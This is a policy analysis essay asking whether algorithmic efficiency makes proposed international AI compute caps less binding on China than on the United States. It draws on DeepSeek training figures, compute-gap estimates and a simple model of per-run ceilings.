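# Does algorithmic efficiency make compute caps less binding on China than on the United States?

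## What is a compute cap, and what does algorithmic efficiency have to do with it?

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computation that a country or company may use for artificial intelligence. Several groups of researchers have proposed one, usually as part of an international agreement to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Computation is an attractive target for limits because it needs specialized chips that only a handful of firms can make. The United States has far more of these chips than China, so an equal limit would seem to take more away from the Americans.

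DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, complicated this picture when it released cheap and capable models in December 2024 and January 2025. If Chinese laboratories have learned to get more out of each unit of computation, that could be another reason an equal limit would constrain them less. This claim about efficiency is easy to confuse with the separate fact of who owns more chips.

### Compute and where it goes

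"Compute" can mean the computation itself or the chips that supply it. Developers measure a training run in total FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and rate chips in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips in 2026 were equivalent to around 20 million H100s.

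Chips in use run well below their peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training, the long first stage of training a model, runs at 15 to 35 percent of peak speed. At 35 percent, 10,000 H100s would need about a month to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and 1,000 would need about eleven months. So a limit on chips also limits the size of a training run, but only loosely, because a developer can run fewer chips for longer.

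AI companies use compute in three ways. Before the final training run, they experiment, which includes running trials at various scales, testing ideas that fail, and generating artificial training data. The final training run then produces the model they release. They also use compute to run the released model for users, which the industry calls inference.

The final training run, which is what most people picture, accounts for a small part of compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6 percent. Inference cost OpenAI another $1.8 billion that year, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Final runs also took a small share at two much smaller Chinese companies, 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million, over slightly different periods.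 These estimates cover only three companies, have wide error bars, and measure money, not FLOP. Final runs probably make up a somewhat higher share of actual operations, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Still, a rule that restricted only the biggest training runs would not affect most of this spending.

Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to Chinese owners, as reported in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Chinese companies can use more chips than this because they also rent them abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that renting supplied roughly a fifth of China's compute in November 2026.

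### Kinds of cap

Proposals for "a cap on compute" can mean quite different things:

- A per-run ceiling limits the total FLOP that may go into training one model. A developer may train as many models below the ceiling as it likes.
- A limit on total compute gives a country or developer a budget of FLOP for all its work over some period. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of 10²¹ FLOP per month.
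- A hardware cap limits the chips, or the FLOP/s, that a country or developer may own or use. In Barnett's example, a cap of 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would allow five H100s, or sixteen of the older A100s.
- A freeze holds each side at the compute it already has.

Most of the detailed proposals begin with the per-run ceiling. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four give numbers, and all four would forbid training runs above a ceiling, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of those four would also forbid computing capacity above a certain FLOP/s, and the other two would cap chip production. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has a separate, lower ceiling for post-training, the further training that turns an existing model into a better one. It also has a threshold above which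 an international authority would monitor a run without forbidding it.

Unlike the rest, a freeze preserves whatever gap exists on the day it starts. This is as much a political problem as a technical one. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place.

A cap is binding on a side that would otherwise use more compute than the cap allows, and slack for a side that would not. Suppose the compute-rich side wants to use 100 units of compute on its next model and the compute-poor side can manage only 10. A cap of 50 units per training run binds only the compute-rich side, because the other side has too few chips to reach it. A cap of 5 binds both. Algorithmic efficiency doesn't affect whether the caps bind in this example, but it does affect how much capability each side gets out of the compute it has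 left.

### Efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Better methods and data raise it. If a new method halves the FLOP needed to train a model of a given quality, a developer with 10 units of compute can do what used to take 20. Its physical compute is still 10, but its effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) has doubled to 20. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names effective compute as the measure that captures such gains.

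Barnett, citing earlier estimates, says algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. But the proposed caps limit FLOP or FLOP/s, which are physical quantities, so effective compute can keep growing under a fixed cap. For this reason, Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly.

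*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the standard account of who benefits from better efficiency. It splits the path from money to results into two steps. In the notation of the longer 2023 version, an investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ is how much computation a dollar buys. That budget then yields a performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ is algorithmic efficiency. Both functions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to both cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Once a side reaches a cap set in FLOP or FLOP/s, the treaty rather than its spending fixes *b*, so cheaper hardware no longer helps and only improvements in *f*ₐ can raise performance.

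Better efficiency has two effects in their model. Suppose one side has 100 units of compute, the other has 10, and some capability takes 20 units to train, so only the compute-rich side has it. Then both sides learn a method that halves all compute requirements. The capability now takes 10 units, so the compute-poor side can train it too. This is the access effect. The compute-rich side can now do with its 100 units what used to take 200, which may be enough for a capability nobody had before. This is the performance effect. It also lifts the compute-poor side, from the equivalent of 10 units to 20, so the ratio between them is still ten to one.

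Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors in compute can keep reaching new capabilities first, even as others catch up with the old ones. This conclusion depends on three stated simplifications: each actor's spending stays constant, all actors have equal access to efficiency improvements, and each can use only the models it trains itself. Equal access matters most here. If only the compute-poor side knew the new method, it would have 20 effective units against 100, and the gap would shrink from 10:1 to 5:1.

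A constant ratio also doesn't guarantee a constant advantage. On tasks with a performance ceiling, such as recognizing handwritten digits, the leader eventually stops improving and the others catch up. Pilz and colleagues also expect that leaders will often raise their spending faster than others and keep some discoveries to themselves, which would widen the gap. The model is conceptual and includes no measurements of how steep any of these curves are. Heim and Pilz acknowledge in a plain-language summary, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, that it is "far from clear" how competition between developers will evolve.

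### The dispute over DeepSeek

Almost all published arguments about Chinese efficiency concern export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to slow Chinese AI. In December 2024, DeepSeek published a model called V3 and put the cost of its final training run at $5.6 million. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A week later, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day. People in Washington asked whether the controls had failed or even backfired.

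*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, January 29, 2025) argued that the controls had backfired because "scarcity fosters innovation". In its account, engineers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well, while Chinese engineers could not "brute-force" their way to the top and so looked for methods that needed less computing power. The commentary predicted that once China can also make its own leading chips, it will have both the capacity and the efficient algorithms. It added that this argument held only if DeepSeek's cost claims were accurate.

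Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim replied a week later in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). Their reply largely applies the two-effects model, which Heim developed with two co-authors. They argued that American companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips can use DeepSeek's discoveries to train something stronger. They added that experiments and deployment also need compute, so a shortage limits how many new ideas a laboratory can try. They also doubted that DeepSeek was a good example of scarcity. It had access to a cluster of 10,000 A100s from before the controls, and it trained V3 on a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and that Washington did not ban until a year later.

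In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) conceded that the controls steered DeepSeek toward methods that suit the chips it could get. But CSIS added that every leading laboratory, American or Chinese, was already pursuing efficiency, and that DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had been obsessed with it before any controls existed. CSIS also asked how far China would have come without the controls, and pointed out that because Nvidia could not meet demand, most chips not sold to China went to American buyers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to have agreed that the chip shortage hurt the company. He said in July 2024 that its problem was the chip bans and had never been money.

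The evidence on whether scarcity caused the efficiency is weak on both sides. Brookings inferred it from one company and the order of events. Lin and Heim reply that if scarcity produced efficiency, startups with few chips would be leading the field. That argument is not very strong either, since startups are also short of money and staff. CSIS makes the better objection that DeepSeek's gains fell on the existing industry-wide trend, whereas one would expect a jump above the trend if scarcity had sped up progress. Lin and Heim and CSIS do not dispute that DeepSeek's methods were good, and CSIS calls several of them new, but they deny that good methods make chips matter less.

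### From export controls to caps

Applied to caps, the efficiency argument rests on the claim that Chinese laboratories get more capability from each FLOP. Since a cap limits FLOP but not methods, an equal cap would then leave China with more capability than the United States, or at least set China back less.

The replies from RAND and CSIS do not apply as easily to a common cap, because export controls limit one side and a common cap limits both. Their main point was that the United States can apply any new method to a much larger stock of chips, which an equal hardware cap would take away. Suppose the two sides with 100 and 10 units are both held to 10. If both know the method that halves requirements, each has 20 effective units. If only the side that started with 10 knows it, that side leads by 20 to 10. Under a freeze, it would still have trailed by 20 to 100. So an efficiency advantage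 that hardly matters under export controls could decide the outcome under an equal cap, provided that the advantage exists and the other side cannot copy it.

A per-run ceiling falls somewhere in between. It equalizes the largest training runs but leaves the side with more compute all its other chips for experiments and inference, two of the uses Lin and Heim stressed.

If a shortage of chips makes engineers inventive, as Brookings argues, then a cap that binds American laboratories should make their engineers inventive too. Barnett thinks it plausible that strict caps would push researchers in general toward innovations that need less compute. On this view, any Chinese advantage comes from having faced the shortage first, and it might not last long once both sides face it.

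A common cap is still hypothetical. The limits that exist are one-sided, and Washington is tightening them. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met that month, the agreement that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described afterwards concerned human involvement in military decisions. He also said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, remained the best that China could buy under license, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If controls like these stayed in force alongside a common cap, they could keep China below the cap by themselves. The cap would then bind only the United States, regardless of how efficient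 Chinese algorithms turned out to be.

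## When would one ceiling constrain the United States more than China?

The efficiency argument conflates how much each side loses under a cap with which side is ahead once the cap applies. A small model separates the two. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen to be easy to follow.

Suppose a trained model's capability equals the logarithm of its effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Each doubling of effective compute then adds the same amount of capability. The United States can put 10 units of compute into its largest training run, and China can put in 1. American efficiency is set to 1, and Chinese efficiency is *a*. The best American model has capability log(10), and the best Chinese model has capability log(*a*). Without a cap, China leads only if *a* is above 10.

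### Three ceilings

A per-run ceiling of 20 units makes no difference, because neither side can reach it.

A ceiling of 2 units binds only the United States. The largest American run shrinks by a factor of 5, from 10 units to 2, while the largest Chinese run stays at 1 unit. American effective compute is then 2 and Chinese effective compute is *a*, so the two are equal if *a* = 2.

A ceiling of 0.5 units binds both countries, cutting the United States' compute by a factor of 20 and China's by a factor of 2. Both then train with the same amount of compute, so China leads if it has any efficiency advantage.

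| Per-run ceiling | US effective compute | Chinese effective compute | US loss | Chinese loss | China leads if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 10 | *a* | none | none | *a* > 10 |
| 2 units | 2 | *a* | factor of 5 | none | *a* > 2 |
| 0.5 units | 0.5 | 0.5*a* | factor of 20 | factor of 2 | *a* > 1 |

Neither loss column contains *a*, because each side's loss under a given ceiling depends only on how much compute it had before. Under the lowest ceiling, for example, China's capability falls from log(*a* × 1) to log(*a* × 0.5), a difference of log(2) for any value of *a*. Any ceiling below 10 units reduces American capability more than Chinese capability, even if Chinese laboratories are only half as efficient as American ones. In that case, the lowest ceiling would cut American compute by a factor of 20, but the United States would still be more capable than China.

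Once a ceiling is in place, efficiency determines who leads, and China needs a smaller efficiency advantage to lead as the ceiling falls. If China's advantage, *a*, is 1.5, it trails under any ceiling above 1.5 units of compute and leads under any ceiling below that. Below 1 unit, further cuts take the same proportion of compute from both sides, so China's lead stays at a factor of *a*.

So in this model, efficiency does not make a cap less binding on China. A cap could, however, turn a small Chinese efficiency advantage into an overall lead if that advantage exists and the cap is low enough.

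In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues list among the costs of their draft treaty that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They do not mention Chinese efficiency in that list, and in the model the loss does not depend on it, because a ceiling that binds both sides removes whatever part of the lead came from bigger training runs. They think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, which suggests how big the lead is.

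In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas expects China to look for algorithms that need less compute, because they would make American chip controls matter less. But his argument concerns export controls, not a cap on both countries.

### Where efficiency does change how hard a cap bites

The result that *a* drops out depends most on the assumption that each side always wants as much capability as it can get. Suppose instead that both sides only want a particular product, such as a coding assistant good enough to sell, and that it takes 4 units of compute to build at American efficiency. If *a* = 4, China needs only 1 unit. Under a ceiling of 2 units, China can build the assistant and the United States cannot, so China's efficiency does make the cap slack for it. This may describe some commercial products, but it seems a poor description of laboratories competing to build the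 most capable model in the world, since they would use any compute they saved to build a better model.

It also matters whether the treaty caps physical or effective compute. If it limited effective compute to 2 units, with *a* = 4, the United States would have to cut its largest run from 10 physical units to 2, and China would have to cut its own from 1 to 0.5. Efficiency would then make the cap more binding on China. Such a ceiling would be much harder to enforce, because an inspector can count chips and hours but can't measure *a* without knowing how good each laboratory's methods and data are.

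The model also assumes that *a* is the same at every scale, but some methods help more in large runs than in small ones. A side that had built its training around such methods would lose efficiency as well as compute when its runs shrank. The United States is the side used to large runs, so under a low ceiling it could lose more than the table shows.

### A freeze, and the runs a ceiling leaves over

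Under a freeze, the United States stays ahead by a factor of 10/*a*, which is ten if the two sides are equally efficient and five if *a* = 2. Both sides keep their existing compute but give up future growth, which has been fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

China could still overtake the United States under a freeze if its methods improved faster. Suppose the two sides start with equal efficiency, and Chinese methods then improve by a factor of 4 each year while American methods improve by a factor of 3. After *t* years the American lead is 10 × (3/4)^*t*, which falls to 1, or parity, after about eight years. If Chinese methods had started out twice as efficient (*a* = 2), it would take about five and a half years.

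It would be hard for China to keep improving its algorithms faster than the United States for eight years, when the United States has ten times as much compute for experiments and can study China's published work. By then, American efficiency would have risen about 6,600-fold and Chinese efficiency about 65,500-fold. If the agreement was meant to keep AI below some dangerous level, it would probably have failed well before China took the lead. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms as well as training. An effective ban on such research would hold *a* at its value when the ban began, and so would preserve any efficiency advantage that China had by then.

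The starting date of a freeze also matters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the American stock kept tripling each year while the Chinese stock only doubled, one more year of negotiation would mean that a freeze preserved a 15:1 gap instead of a 10:1 gap.

These growth rates are invented, but there is evidence that the gap is widening. According to Epoch AI's summaries in *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the share could be around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory that year, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia. However, Huawei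 is not China's only source of compute, and a change in what Washington lets Nvidia sell to China could narrow the gap.

Under a per-run ceiling, the United States could still use its extra compute to train more models. If the ceiling is 0.5 units, and American developers can run 10 units of training at a time while Chinese developers can run 1, American developers can train twenty models of the maximum size at once and Chinese developers two. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment to explain why export controls had not stopped China from training competitive models. A company with fewer production lines can still make a flagship product, but it cannot make as many products or try as many designs. The comparison also fits a per-run ceiling, except that both sides' flagship products would have the same maximum size.

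It is hard to say how much the extra runs would help. American developers could try twenty training recipes and release the best result, or train separate models for different kinds of work. They would also learn from the failures, which would raise American efficiency and lower *a*. If *a* started at 1.5, American developers would need to make their training only 1.5 times as efficient to match China's, assuming Chinese methods did not improve. But the logarithm in the model applies to compute within a single run, so twenty runs can't be treated as one run with twenty times the compute.

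An equal hardware cap closes this loophole, because it applies the arithmetic of the three ceilings to all of a country's compute.

### The proposed ceilings and actual training runs

In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Scher and colleagues propose the lowest ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) both propose 10²⁷.

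The largest known training run is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One of the better-supported estimates for a Chinese model is Epoch AI's figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for ByteDance's Doubao-pro. Epoch AI rates that estimate as high-precision because it could calculate it from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. By these estimates, Grok 4 used about twenty times as much training compute as Doubao-pro, but Doubao-pro is not necessarily the largest Chinese run, and newer Chinese models may well have used more.

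| Proposal | Ceiling (FLOP) | Cut from Grok 4's size | Cut from Doubao-pro's size | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | factor of 500 | factor of 25 | both |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | factor of 50 | factor of 2.5 | both |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ | none | none | neither on these figures, the United States first if runs grow |

On these figures, a ceiling would have to lie between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to bind only the American side, and none of the four proposals falls in that range. A ceiling of 10²⁶, for instance, would shrink the largest American run by a factor of 5 and leave Doubao-pro unaffected. China would then lead only if *a* were above 4. With a ceiling of 10²⁵ or below, any advantage would be enough for China to lead.

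Since 2025, American training runs have probably grown large enough that the higher ceiling, 10²⁷ FLOP, would constrain only the United States. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest American run passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2025. A run the size of Doubao-pro would have to grow fortyfold to reach the ceiling, which would take a little over two years at the same rate. When one side's runs are twenty times larger and both sides grow fivefold a year, a fixed ceiling constrains only the larger side for just under two years and then constrains both.

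Nobody outside the companies can check whether the trend continued, because American developers have mostly stopped publishing the figures needed to estimate it. Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in its data was Grok 3, in February 2025, and it projects by extrapolation that there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

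The largest run is also a doubtful measure of what the United States would lose. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model to date, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that it lacked the other laboratories' algorithmic improvements. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an estimate it labels speculative, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong American model from early 2025, at 3.4 × 10²⁵, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. A ceiling of 10²⁵ would cut a run the size of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by a factor of 3.4, compared with 50 for the largest run, and the American loss would be much closer to the Chinese one.

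Smaller models from both countries used similar amounts of training compute, just above the lowest ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both exceed Scher and colleagues' ceiling by similar margins and would be illegal to train under it, but Al Ramiah's ceiling would allow both.

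Past training runs can also understate what China could do. Huawei has an AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. If its chips ran at 35 percent of their peak speed, the site could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days, so a ceiling at that level would certainly bind China. The site would need more than thirteen months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about fourteen times Horinger's capacity, according to Epoch AI, and could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month.

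Harithas argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that this kind of concentration matters more than national totals. He says China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up, and that it could already build clusters of 100,000 processors, the size of the largest American training clusters when he wrote. He expects the strategy to fail in the long run, when a single model may require millions of chips. A per-run ceiling would stop the growth in run sizes that Harithas expects to shut China out, so it would help the side with fewer chips even if that side had no efficiency advantage.

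### How large is the gap in total compute?

The model's 10:1 ratio is a round number, but it falls within the range of published estimates of the national gap, which run from about 3:1 to about 14:1. The estimates differ mostly because they count different things.

The most recent figures, which come from customs records and data on China's own chip production, count chips by location. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner and gives a ratio of about 14 to 1, with five American companies owning over 70 percent. The count by owner leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

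Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The researchers combined evidence on chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains with evidence on chips for sale in China. They are very unsure how much smuggling goes undetected, so their range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

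ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count everything that Chinese developers can use:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | about 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | about 452,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | about 904,000 |
| Chips that Chinese companies use remotely | about 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

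That is around 14 percent of the world total. If the United States had access to all the rest, rather than nearly all, its advantage would be about 6:1. ChinaTalk gives a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for China and calls the part about remote use "the mother of all uncertainties". A separate ChinaTalk article worked backwards from how much compute China's AI industry seems to need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This agreement lends the estimate a little support, although the article's author describes much of his method as guesswork.

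RAND said in a 2025 commentary that the United States has "roughly 10 times" China's compute, but the shares it gave, 77 and 12 percent, work out to a little over six times. CSIS projected 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and about 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, and acknowledges that the gap in compute is larger than this ratio of about 3:1. The count ignores speed, and many of the Chinese chips are H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with export controls. ChinaTalk counts one H20 as about 0.15 of an H100.

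The gap in compute is wider between individual laboratories than between countries. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. The South China Morning Post reported his remarks, and eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) relayed them. He added that serving customers already takes up the vast majority of Chinese laboratories' compute, leaving little for research.

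Lin gave no figures, but his claim is plausible. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million, more than twice ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million for all of China. If Lin is right, a Chinese laboratory would have had between 17,000 and 170,000 H100-equivalents. The upper half of that range seems more likely for the largest Chinese companies, since 17,000 is a tiny part of China's total. But China divides its compute among dozens of developers, as Blablová and Rahman note in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025).

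At 35 percent of peak speed, China's 2.8 million H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. That is enough for 3,000 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30 runs of 10²⁷, if China used its chips for nothing else. The United States, with 72 percent of the world's 20 million, could manage about 16,000 of the smaller runs or 160 of the larger. If each run were capped at 10²⁵ FLOP, both countries would have plenty of attempts, and the extra American ones would probably add little. The fivefold difference in the number of attempts could matter quite a lot if the cap were 10²⁷.

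### Counting chips under a hardware cap

A hardware cap would have to specify which country's allowance rented chips count against. ByteDance uses a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that it developed with the American company Oracle. The cluster could count against the allowance of Malaysia, where the chips are, the United States, if Oracle owns them, or China, because a Chinese company uses them. ChinaTalk estimates that chips Chinese companies use remotely make up more than a third of China's compute. If the treaty counted only chips on Chinese soil toward China's cap, China could stay well under it while its companies trained models abroad.

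Hidden chips create a similar problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can mostly find undisguised facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but that nobody could rule out deliberately hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000. At 35 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would exceed a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three days. A government that thought its laboratories were more efficient would expect to get more from every hidden chip, so an efficiency advantage makes cheating more rewarding even where it doesn't change how tightly the legal limit binds.

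Some of the proposed hardware limits would affect the two countries' existing sites very differently. Besides capping training runs, Miotti and colleagues would forbid computing capacity above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s), and Aguirre would forbid it above 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s). If the limits applied to single data centers, both Horinger and Colossus 2 would exceed Miotti's. Colossus 2 would also exceed Aguirre's, by more than tenfold, but Horinger would stay just below it until about the start of 2028, when Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents.

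Even that depends on which operations the treaty counts. These equivalents assume 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, so Horinger would already be over the limit if the treaty counted 8-bit operations.

Rated speed is also an imperfect guide to what a chip can do in a real training run. In tests that Blablová and Rahman cite, a single Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, reached about 80 percent of its rated speed, a slightly higher share than Nvidia's H100 reached on a comparable task. But when developers connect thousands of chips, Huawei's network moves data between them less than half as fast as Nvidia's, its software crashes more often, and its large clusters have historically spent more of their time idle. If a hardware cap gave both countries the same rated FLOP/s and China had to use Huawei chips,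 China would get less training done. A Chinese advantage in algorithms would have to make up for that shortfall before the cap constrained the United States more than China.

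## What did Chinese labs make cheaper, and would it count under a cap?

A developer can make AI cheaper by doing fewer operations, doing the same operations faster, using less memory, or cutting the cost of running the finished model. Only the first leaves room to train a better model under a per-run cap. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, have done all four and described their methods in unusual detail.

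### The compute behind DeepSeek-V3

A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) used for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, each parameter requires about two operations to process the token and about four more to calculate how to correct the model.

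According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The usual comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and Meta reported training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 11.5 times as much as V3.

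Chip time gives a check on these figures. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that Llama's final run took 30.84 million hours on H100s, while V3's took 2.788 million hours on H800s. The H800 is the export version of the H100, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. Dividing operations by chip time gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip for both models, roughly a third of the chips' peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. So V3 took less chip time because it needed fewer operations, not because DeepSeek got more operations per second from each chip.

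The same rule gives estimates for newer Chinese models, using the inputs in Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026):

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
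| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Pro's estimated training compute is just under the 10²⁵ FLOP ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. But the estimate leaves out post-training and the computation used to compare tokens with one another, so the true total is probably over the ceiling.

Llama is a poor measure of the best American practice. It is a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, while V3 uses only some of them. This accounts for nearly all of the difference in compute, since Llama uses 10.9 times as many parameters per token and the two models trained on similar amounts of data. V3's approach was already public, and DeepSeek's report cites work on it from 2017 and 2021, much of it by researchers at Google. Llama became the standard comparison largely because Meta published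 the figures. A fair comparison of the two countries would need an American model of similar design and date.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total cost of $5.576 million. At the same price, Llama's run would have cost about $62 million.

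The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, and it isn't what DeepSeek paid for its cluster of 2,048 H800s. During post-training, DeepSeek used outputs from a model in its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and the 5,000 hours do not seem to include the training of that model.

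The figure is believable as the cost of one final run, since it fits the FLOP estimate and an ordinary rate of chip use. It is little help in estimating what another company would spend to develop V3 from scratch. It also doesn't show how a hardware cap or a limit on total compute would apply, because both would count the experiments the figure omits.

### Mixture of experts

V3 needs few operations for its size because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of an ordinary language model consists of large blocks of parameters that process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides these blocks into many small networks, called experts. A component called a router scores how well each expert suits a token, and the token goes only to the experts with the highest scores. The model then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the higher-scoring experts. V3 uses 5.5 percent of its 671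 billion parameters for any one token.

The router may keep choosing the same few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and the chips that hold them idle. Developers usually penalize uneven choices during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small adjustment that affects only whether the router chooses it. After each training step, the software lowers the adjustment for overused experts and raises it for underused ones.

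The compute this design saves at equal quality is hard to estimate exactly, but it lies somewhere between none and 18-fold. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as many operations as V3 on the same data and would probably have been better, while one with 37 billion parameters would have needed the same number of operations as V3 and would probably have been worse.

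Whatever its size, this saving would count under a per-run ceiling, because V3 performs fewer operations. It would also count under a hardware cap, because a chip with fewer operations to do finishes sooner. However, the design needs a lot of memory, since the chips must hold all 671 billion parameters even though each token uses only a small fraction of them.

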